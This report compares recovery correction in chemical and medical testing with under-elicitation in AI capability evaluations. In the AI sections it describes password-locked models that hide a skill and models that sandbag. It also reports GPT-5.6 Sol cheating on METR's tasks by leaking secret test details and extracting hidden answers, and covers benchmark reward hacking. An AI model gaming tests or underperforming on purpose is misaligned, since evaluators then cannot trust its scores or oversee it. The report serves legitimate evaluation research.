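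Guidance for these laboratories nevertheless favours correction. The 2019 international specification on measurement uncertainty in medical laboratories, ISO/TS 20914, advises a laboratory that finds a medically significant bias to eliminate it or correct for it, and to include the uncertainty of the correction. Frenkel and colleagues gave similar advice that year. A laboratory that isn't allowed to correct can report the problem to the manufacturer or buy a different test.

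An uncorrected bias does less harm in medicine if doctors compare the result with figures that have the same bias. Suppose healthy people have between 2.20 and 2.60 mmol/L of calcium in their blood, and a laboratory's method reads 5% low. If the laboratory sets its normal range by testing healthy people with this method, the range will be 2.09 to 2.47. A patient whose true level is 2.65 gets a result of 2.52 and is correctly flagged as high. The same result would look normal against the textbook limit of 2.60. Correcting the patient's result but not the laboratory's range would cause the opposite mistake, because a healthy person at 2.50 would appear to have too much calcium.

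A constant bias largely cancels when a doctor looks for a change between two results from the same laboratory, but not when the second result comes from a laboratory with a different bias.

American laboratories deliberately keep an old bias in their measurements of HbA1c, the share of a patient's haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. Doctors use HbA1c to monitor diabetes, and they based their treatment targets on a large American trial, published in 1993, which showed that lowering it reduces complications. The trial's method also counted some other substances, and the more specific reference method that chemists later developed gives results 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. American laboratories still report on the trial's scale, on which the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes is 6.5%. The reference method gives about 4.8% for blood at that threshold. If laboratories corrected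 their results without changing the threshold, many people with diabetes would appear healthy. The old scale works because manufacturers calibrate their tests to it, which makes the bias nearly the same everywhere, and because chemists know the formula for converting between the scales.

### When the limit has the same bias

The best argument for a convention of not correcting results, which HbA1c illustrates, is that limits are also derived from data. If those data were uncorrected, correcting only the new result makes it no longer comparable with the limit.

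Let c be the true content of a sample, T the number written into law, R_T the recovery of the method behind that number, and R the recovery of the laboratory that checks the sample. The limit then stands for a true content of T/R_T. An uncorrected reading is R × c, and it exceeds T when

c > T/R

If R equals R_T, this is the intended limit, and nobody needs to know either recovery. If the laboratory corrects its result, the comparison becomes c > T, which is too strict whenever the original method lost some of the substance.

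If the grain limit of 10 µg/kg came from a survey of good farms that used the laboratory's method without correcting for its 80% recovery, the limit would correspond to an actual toxin content of 12.5 µg/kg. The grain, with a corrected result of 10.6 µg/kg, would then be legal, but comparing that result directly with 10 µg/kg would reject a batch that the regulator meant to allow.

Pesticide limits come closer to this situation than limits based on toxicity. Regulators derive them mainly from field trials, which show how much residue remains when farmers use a pesticide as directed, and then check that this amount is safe to eat. The international experts who evaluate these trials for Codex normally record residues without adjusting them for recovery. The European Commission's 2026 regulation applies the same principle to sample preparation. The laboratory must follow the procedure used in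 setting the limit, even if that means including parts that people don't normally eat.

A common rule also keeps laboratories from deciding whether to correct after they have seen the result. A rule that everyone must correct would do this too, but laboratories could still choose which recovery to use. The pesticide guidance allows the average from the method's original validation, the average from later checks, or the recovery measured alongside the sample. If these were 78%, 82% and 88%, the grain result would be 10.9, 10.4 or 9.7 µg/kg, so the choice would determine whether the result was above or below the limit. A regulator could prescribe one of the three, though the most suitable one depends on what data the laboratory has.

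Not correcting gives the intended limit only if the recoveries match, and laboratories' recoveries often differ. With the survey-based limit, a laboratory that recovers 70% reports 10 µg/kg when the grain contains 14.3 µg/kg, and one that recovers 95% reports it when the grain contains 10.5, whereas the intended limit is 12.5. European laboratories may use methods with average recoveries from 70% to 120%, for both mycotoxins and pesticides. Under the pesticide guidance, two laboratories that recover 81% and 119% can both leave their results uncorrected. For a true content of 10 µg/kg, they would report 8.1 and 11.9. The narrower range for mycotoxins still allows results from 9.0 to 11.0. A shared rule therefore makes results comparable only if the laboratories also use the same method, or at least have the same recovery.

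Methods also change over time. If the grain laboratory buys a better solvent and its recovery rises from 80% to 95%, its reading for the same grain rises from 8.5 to 10.1. Farmers whose grain was acceptable last year would fail this year despite changing nothing, and the results would appear to show contamination rising by almost a fifth. Codex can set a date for replacing a method that defines the measurand, but a laboratory may change the solvent in an ordinary method without anyone reconsidering the limit.

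The argument also doesn't apply when the limit comes from health data. If toxicologists feed weighed doses of a toxin to animals and calculate that grain is safe up to 10 µg/kg, recovery losses don't affect that figure. Leaving results uncorrected at 80% recovery then raises the effective limit to 12.5 µg/kg. Many limits combine both kinds of evidence. The EU sets limits for many contaminants as low as producers can reasonably achieve, which depends on surveys of food, while also considering the health risk.

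Even where the recoveries match, a regulator who knows them could raise the limit to 12.5 µg/kg and require laboratories to correct their results. This would give the same decisions and continue to work when laboratories changed their methods. The case for not correcting is therefore strongest for old limits, where nobody recorded the recovery but laboratories still use much the same method.

### Who gains from a low reading

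When the law sets a maximum, an uncorrected low reading favours the seller, and consumers bear the risk. A company that chooses its own laboratory for tests before shipment therefore has a reason to prefer one with poor recovery. When the limit is a minimum, such as the vitamin content promised on a label, a low reading harms the seller instead. In medicine the effect depends on the test. A falsely low glucose result can delay treatment for diabetes, while a falsely low haemoglobin result can lead to treatment for anaemia that the patient doesn't need.

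Widening the uncertainty to cover a bias doesn't protect consumers if the authorities subtract U from the result before deciding whether to reject the food. If grain contains 13 µg/kg and recovery is 80%, the reading is 10.4. The corrected result is 13.0 ± 1.5, with a lower end of 11.5, so the authorities reject the grain. The uncorrected result is 10.4 ± 0.6, with a lower end of 9.8, so they accept it. If the laboratory adds the known bias of 2.6 to its uncertainty, it reports 10.4 ± 3.2, and the lower end drops to 7.2, even further from rejection.

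There are good reasons to require strong proof before destroying someone's goods, and subtracting U already gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. An uncorrected bias adds a second allowance, which is larger for laboratories with poorer recovery. Unless the limit has the same bias, this second allowance doesn't correspond to any level of risk that the regulator chose.

From 2027, the European Commission will let authorities use a smaller uncertainty for pesticides when the level found would take a consumer's estimated intake above the acute reference dose, the amount a person can safely eat within a day. That estimate depends on the measured level, so correcting the result can change whether the exception applies. If a consumer would reach the dose by eating food that contains 10 µg/kg, an uncorrected result of 8.5 µg/kg puts the intake at 85% of the dose, too low for the exception, while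 the corrected result of 10.6 µg/kg puts it at 106%.

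## AI capability tests, 2023 to 2026: how far scores fall short

Researchers usually measure under-elicitation by testing the same model with weaker and then stronger elicitation and comparing the scores, because they have no known true score to check against. If nothing has inflated the higher score, the weaker test fell short by at least the difference, since an even better setup might raise the score further.

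How far a score falls short depends on the measurand. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote example guidelines in which the score should represent what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, partly because other people may fine-tune the model or prompt it better. By that definition, a score will usually be too low if the tester doesn't try to improve the model's performance first.

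### Improvements after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results on techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools or picking the best of many answers. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is the computing power it would have taken to reach the improved score by training alone. Toolformer, a small model taught to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20.

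Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds. The gains also depended heavily on the task. Fine-tuning a model on human instructions improved its ability to follow instructions by more than a 3,900-fold increase in training would have, but it didn't improve performance on many other language tests.

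Developers now apply many of these techniques before release, which leaves less for a tester to add. METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, from programming to question answering. The raw model succeeded on 5%. The version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools succeeded on 30% with the same simple software around it. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step, which raised the success rate to 38%.

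That last gain was not statistically significant, since the two scores were each uncertain by about 6 percentage points. METR thought its estimates might be too high, because it had partly selected for tasks on which such agents had some success. It thought they might also be too low, because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service. Two widely used open-source agents did worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so extra software can also lower a score.

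### Models with a known hidden skill

METR could not say how far 38% was from the best that GPT-4 could do. To measure that gap, a tester needs a model whose ability is known in advance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password.

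A password-locked model resembles a reference material. Its score with the password corresponds to the certified content, and the recovery is the share of that score that the tester obtains without the password. If a model solves 60% of a set of problems with the password, and 54% without it after the tester has fine-tuned it, the recovery is 90%.

On tasks that need a long answer, such as writing code, one good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the worked solutions came from a weaker model, recovery often stayed well below 100%, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from the correct ones. This recovered most of the skill in programming but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model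 so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

A skill planted in a model for a test may be easier to bring out than one that has gone unnoticed for other reasons, just as toxin added to grain may be easier to extract than toxin already in it. The researchers trained the model to be especially good at the task, then put the skill behind a simple switch, a password. In a small-scale experiment, models that had learned to hide a skill from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned to hide it afterwards. A model might also hold back on purpose when it recognises a test, and a tester could not assume that the methods that worked on password-locked models would work on it.

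Unlike a solvent, which cannot create toxin, fine-tuning can teach a model something it could not do before, so the apparent recovery can exceed 100%. Under METR's definition this is not an error, because a skill that someone could easily add counts towards the capability. The password reveals only what some prompt could have brought out, so it gives no certified value for a model with new tools or much more training. These experiments mostly used models of about 7 billion parameters, so a good recovery in them does not establish the recovery for a far larger model on another task.

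### More computing power during the test

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (short words or parts of words) that a model can produce while working on a problem. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, raised the caps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. When an attempt grew too long for the model's memory, the model summarised its earlier work and carried on. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right.

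| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
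| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |

The size of the increase in the limit does not predict the gain in score. HealthBench scores hardly changed with more than 600 times the usual limit, while FrontierMath scores rose 12 points with a tenfold increase. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the set had only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points.

Hacking tests were among those where the full size of the gap could not be measured. McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier results for ten models on 71 short hacking challenges, and all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. The threshold for counting a score as rising was low, at one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, but because the scores had not levelled off, even those at the largest budget are only a lower limit on what these models can do.

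The gap also seems to change between model generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A shortfall measured on last year's model could therefore understate this year's.

Letting a model submit several answers added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark. Part of this gain came from the scoring, which counted a task as solved if any answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer of models that had no feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Extra answers are of little use to someone who can't tell which one is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right, but only 9 when it was not. The larger figure may be the relevant one for hacking, because a hacker finds out at once whether a break-in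 has worked, but a doctor asking for a diagnosis gets no such signal.

### The software around the model

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects a model to its task. It passes on instructions, runs the tools the model calls for, and determines how much earlier work the model can still see. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a typical example. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models. The paper also cites differences of nearly 48 points for a single model on another benchmark.

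More controlled comparisons have found smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness moved a model's score by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest of these differences could be distinguished from chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test of three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in success and failure, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. If about half of the attempts succeed, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points between harnesses, and 2.7% to about 8 points between models. One of the three models scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

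Stronger models may depend less on the harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores for the 2024 model GPT-4o range from 23.2% to 38.8% between harnesses, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a wider gap for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% under weak elicitation and 62.2% under strong. The paper starts from the hypothesis that this gap shrinks as models improve. But Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro, so the pattern does not hold across benchmarks.

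Chance accounts for some of these differences, especially in small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests of three models in four harnesses on the same 15 customer-service tasks. Each model's score varied by 0.20 to 0.27 across harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers repeated one combination unchanged, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. This difference suggests a standard deviation of about 0.09 per run, though one pair of runs is weak evidence. With that much noise, the best and worst of four equally good harnesses would differ by about 0.19. However, the same harness came last for all three models, which suggests that at least part of the difference between harnesses is real.

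The harness can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that agreement between harnesses on the ranking of models ranges from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 would be full agreement. A shortfall that was the same for every model would not change the ranking.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent gap in scores between two harnesses came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The games come with no instructions, so a model has to discover each game's rules and goal by trying things out. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

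In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in the official harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record once it grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of cutting off the record, the score rose to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it uses both settings in its own products.

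In September ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games using two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for keeping the reasoning and shortening the record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

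| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

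OpenAI's memory features account for practically the whole difference between the best score without them, 62.7%, and the best score with them, 99.9%. Extra spending cannot explain the difference, because the higher score cost about $7,000 less. ARC Prize also did not get 99.9% by picking a lucky run, since every score with the features was at least 96.7%. Astra did better with the features at no reasoning effort than without them at maximum effort.

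The gap ranges from 36 to 81 points for one model on one set of games, and it does not carry over from one model to another. The new settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9, but applying that factor to Astra's 62.7% would give an impossible 180%. Adding Sol's gain of 25 points would give 88%, about 11 points below Astra's actual score at the same effort level. The games were different, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but a tester trying to predict Astra's result had no closer comparison to use.

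ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things and will publish both. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, and the other estimates how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. The comparison that spread in the press mixed the two by setting Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains in correcting the site's own earlier report. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

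### FrontierMath Erdős

Money and repeated attempts mattered more in a mathematics test published the same month. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026, most of them by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, and four other models settled none.

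Epoch AI, the research group where Adamczewski works, then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and various changes to the harness. Counting every attempt, Astra settled 5.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (in the benchmark score) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (in the benchmark score) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
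| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so the limit alone would have excluded them. The benchmark run gives direct evidence that the budget was decisive for conjecture 1. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software counted spending at the lower prices of an older model. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to between $545 and $572, and Astra disproved conjecture 1 during the overrun, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score. The other two conjectures each took three attempts to produce one success, so luck also played a part. The harness varied too, so nobody can say how much the budget, luck and the harness each contributed.

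Spending more did not help with most of the list. Epoch made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, two to five for each, and Astra settled none of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the cost of all attempts as over $220,000 and that of the benchmark run as roughly $20,000. The $20,000 figure matches 68 attempts at $300 each, but with the overrun, the run must have cost about $37,000. Epoch therefore spent at least six times as much to find two and a half times as many solutions.

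This gap, from 3% to 7%, is small in percentage points compared with Astra's 37-point gain on ARC-AGI-3. As a ratio, though, it is larger, at 2.5 compared with 1.6. Which test fell further short therefore depends on whether the shortfall is an amount to add to the score or a factor to multiply it by.

Requiring a proof in Lean may lower the score further, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in a form that Lean accepts. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. If the measurand is mathematical ability, any such reduction in the score is a bias that a larger budget would only partly remove.

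Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The count includes solutions from any source, so it doesn't show that Astra could have settled 17. Models that train on the published proofs may now score higher on the benchmark without being better at mathematics.

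### Errors that raise scores

The same problem had already undermined SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark of 500 faults in real software. A model passes on a fault if its repair satisfies a set of automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported some errors that raised scores and others that lowered them.

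OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, down to the name of a function that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. These flaws lower scores. A model that failed all 82 tasks and solved every other task in the benchmark would score 83.6%.

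The errors in the other direction come from contamination, where a model has seen the questions or answers in training. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of particular tasks or their official fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

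A score of 80.9% could therefore be too low because of the flawed tests or too high because of contamination, and the audit does not show which error is larger. The audit also covered only tasks that o3 often failed, while tests that wrongly accept a bad repair would mostly be among the tasks that o3 passed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

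Models can also raise their scores by cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes tasks in which a model has to build a prediction program and can exploit shortcuts planted by the researchers. In the 135 runs that a judge labelled as cheating, accuracy was typically 25 percentage points higher on the public data than on fresh data. In the other 689 runs, the typical difference was half a percentage point. The comparison shows how far a score can exceed a model's skill, but it does not independently confirm the judge's labels, because the judge, also an AI model, had seen the results on fresh data.

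Developers can cause a subtler version of this without cheating. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that training exercises increasingly resemble benchmarks. A model that always guesses, for example, scores higher on multiple-choice medical questions but is less useful to a doctor, who needs to know when it is unsure.

Elicitation can push a score too high if the tester tries several setups and reports the best. In the customer-service test, the score from a single run had a standard deviation of roughly 0.09. If four harnesses were equally good, the highest of their four scores would on average be about 0.10 above the model's true success rate, and the excess would look like the result of better elicitation. The tester can check for this by running the highest-scoring harness again on new tasks.

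## What AI developers, evaluators and regulators do about the shortfall

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a rule for adding an estimated shortfall to a capability score, whereas the grain laboratory divides its reading by the recovery. Both companies accept that scores may be too low, so they try to elicit more of a model's capability before they measure it, and they are more cautious in how they use the result.

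Developers explain how they do this in frontier safety policies, which name capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. The policies change quickly. Anthropic, which describes its policy as voluntary, issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### Eliciting more before measuring

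OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI intends its tests to approximate everything an attacker could get a model to do. Testers use the model's most capable settings and the best software available. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, which would let anyone retrain it, testers should also try fine-tuning it.

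They also test a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because refusals can hide much of what a model knows. A model that refuses 40% of the questions and gets 75% of the others right scores only 45%. If the refused questions are no harder than the rest, the same model without refusals would score 75%.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a similar requirement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the summary of the relevant appendix in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art, minimises under-elicitation, and matches both the abilities of likely attackers and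 the model's expected use. The same score can therefore be an adequate estimate of what amateurs could do with the model but too low an estimate for a well-funded team.

The institute also compared what eight developers report about their elicitation. The measures included flexible token limits in hacking tests and "pass@5" scores in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in five attempts. A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt would have an expected pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Such reports give the score and some of the test conditions, but not how much higher a determined tester could have raised the score.

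Developers don't always meet their own standards. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists shortcomings that it found in October 2024, after the policy's first year. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic had described these limitations in an internal report, and it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The log gives no estimate of how many points the missing techniques might have added.

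Anthropic's new policy of October 2024 was less specific about methods. For example, it no longer called for using 1% of compute for elicitation, and instead required testers to match the effort expected of attackers. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, Anthropic had to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. At a minimum, it had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

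The current version, 3.4, no longer contains that requirement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its test results and other evidence about its models. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk but does not specify the methods. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk.

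Better elicitation and repairing a faulty test both correspond to Eurachem's first choice for a large bias, which is to change the method so that the bias disappears. Epoch AI made such a repair in June 2026, when it issued a corrected version of FrontierMath. Suppose that the answer key is wrong for 10% of a test's problems, and that a model solves 80% of the faulty problems and 80% of the rest. It scores 72%, because its correct answers to the faulty problems are marked wrong. Dividing by 0.9 gives the right total, but only because the model does equally well on both groups, an assumption that correcting the key does not require.

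Someone has to test the same model on the original and repaired versions to show how much a repair changed the scores. The repair doesn't fix a budget that is too small or tools that are too weak.

### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Once the runs are complete, testers still have to decide which count as successes. In June 2026 this decision changed one model's score by a factor of more than 20.

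METR (2026) was measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. OpenAI had provided a guide to setting up its own harness, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a version of the model without the usual safeguards.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

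| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

A made-up example shows how much the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours, and a model attempts it ten times, succeeding honestly in three runs, failing in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. On this task alone, the horizon would be below 20 hours, exactly 20 hours, or above 20 hours, respectively.

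All three rules have drawbacks. Counting Sol's cheating as failure understates its skill if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits Sol with work it avoided. Discarding those runs assumes that without cheating Sol would have succeeded as often as in the remaining runs, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the upper end of the interval is almost 900 times the lower end. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was less than five times the lower end.

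METR did not consider any of the three figures for Sol a robust measurement. It instead judged the model from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, also places Sol below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, though OpenAI treats it as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

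METR gave the three figures to disclose how the result depends on a scoring convention, and they should not be read as a raw score and two corrected ones. All three come from the same runs, so none includes an allowance for what Sol might have done with a larger budget, a better harness or more training. The scoring problem and the shortfall overlap a little, because METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced more honest attempts.

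Readers can see how each rule changes the result and choose between the rules. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, and readers have to take METR's word that this review did not change its conclusions. METR warns that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Scores as lower bounds

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because people keep finding better techniques. It says this in its Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second of which it wrote to meet European and Californian requirements.

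A lower bound gives the direction of the bias but not its size, as if the grain laboratory reported "at least 8.5 µg/kg". The grain is illegal if the bound is above the limit, but if the bound is below it, the authority has to decide what to do with grain that may or may not be legal.

OpenAI leaves that decision to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The company sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model scores below them, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. The group can also ask for more evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, or laboratory studies.

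If the tests are easy enough, it is reasonable to conclude from a low score that a model lacks a capability. A model that could plan and carry out a novel cyberattack should have no trouble with simple break-ins, so one that fails at them probably can't do the harder job. But this reasoning holds only if the model failed for lack of ability. If it failed because the harness kept cutting off its record of earlier steps, the easy test is no more informative than a hard one.

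OpenAI writes that its assessments account for uncertainty from elicitation, but its framework gives no formula for this. So a reader who knows that a score is a minimum still can't tell whether OpenAI suspects a shortfall of 2 points or 40.

The label "lower bound" can also be wrong, because a score is a lower bound only if nothing has inflated it. Cheating can add a lot to a score, as Sol's 270 hours shows.

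The Preparedness Framework comes closest to an adjustment when it discusses sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use, for example by deliberately doing badly. The possible responses, according to OpenAI, are to find a form of elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or to use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without it. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the topics it is still researching and does not explain how to calculate the bound.

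An upper bound has a different purpose from a correction. Suppose a model scores 48% and testers believe they have drawn out between 60% and 100% of its ability. Correcting with the middle of that range, 80%, gives an estimate of 48/0.80, or 60%. Using the low end, 60%, gives an upper bound of 48/0.60, or 80%. The upper bound would be a poor estimate of the model's ability, but it is the figure to use when missing a dangerous model would be much worse than restricting a harmless one.

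### Alert levels below the threshold

A developer can also leave the score uncorrected and act before it reaches the threshold. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Since a model could reach a dangerous level between tests, the company planned "early warning evaluations" with an adequate safety buffer. Version 2.0 described a specific "alert threshold" for these evaluations.

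Suppose that a dangerous model would score 60% on some test and that the developer sets the alert level at 40%. A model that scores 45% then triggers a response. The developer would make exactly the same decisions if it added 20 points to every score and compared the total with 60%. If T is the threshold, s the score and m the margin, then

s + m ≥ T is the same condition as s ≥ T − m

Dividing every score by an assumed recovery of two thirds would lead to the same decisions, because 40% is two thirds of 60%. An alert level therefore has the same effect on decisions as a correction, but it leaves the published score uncorrected. This keeps measurement separate from caution, as JCGM recommends for uncertainties and safety limits. Readers can work out the allowance if the developer publishes both levels. They also need to know how much of it is meant for weak elicitation and how much for progress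 before the next test, because the part that new training will use up can't also cover a score that is already too low.

Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the tested model and the threshold. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic dropped the number from its new policy, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

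Even a reliable sixfold buffer might have been too small. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved a model at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. One technique missing from the test could use up most of the buffer, and two could exceed it.

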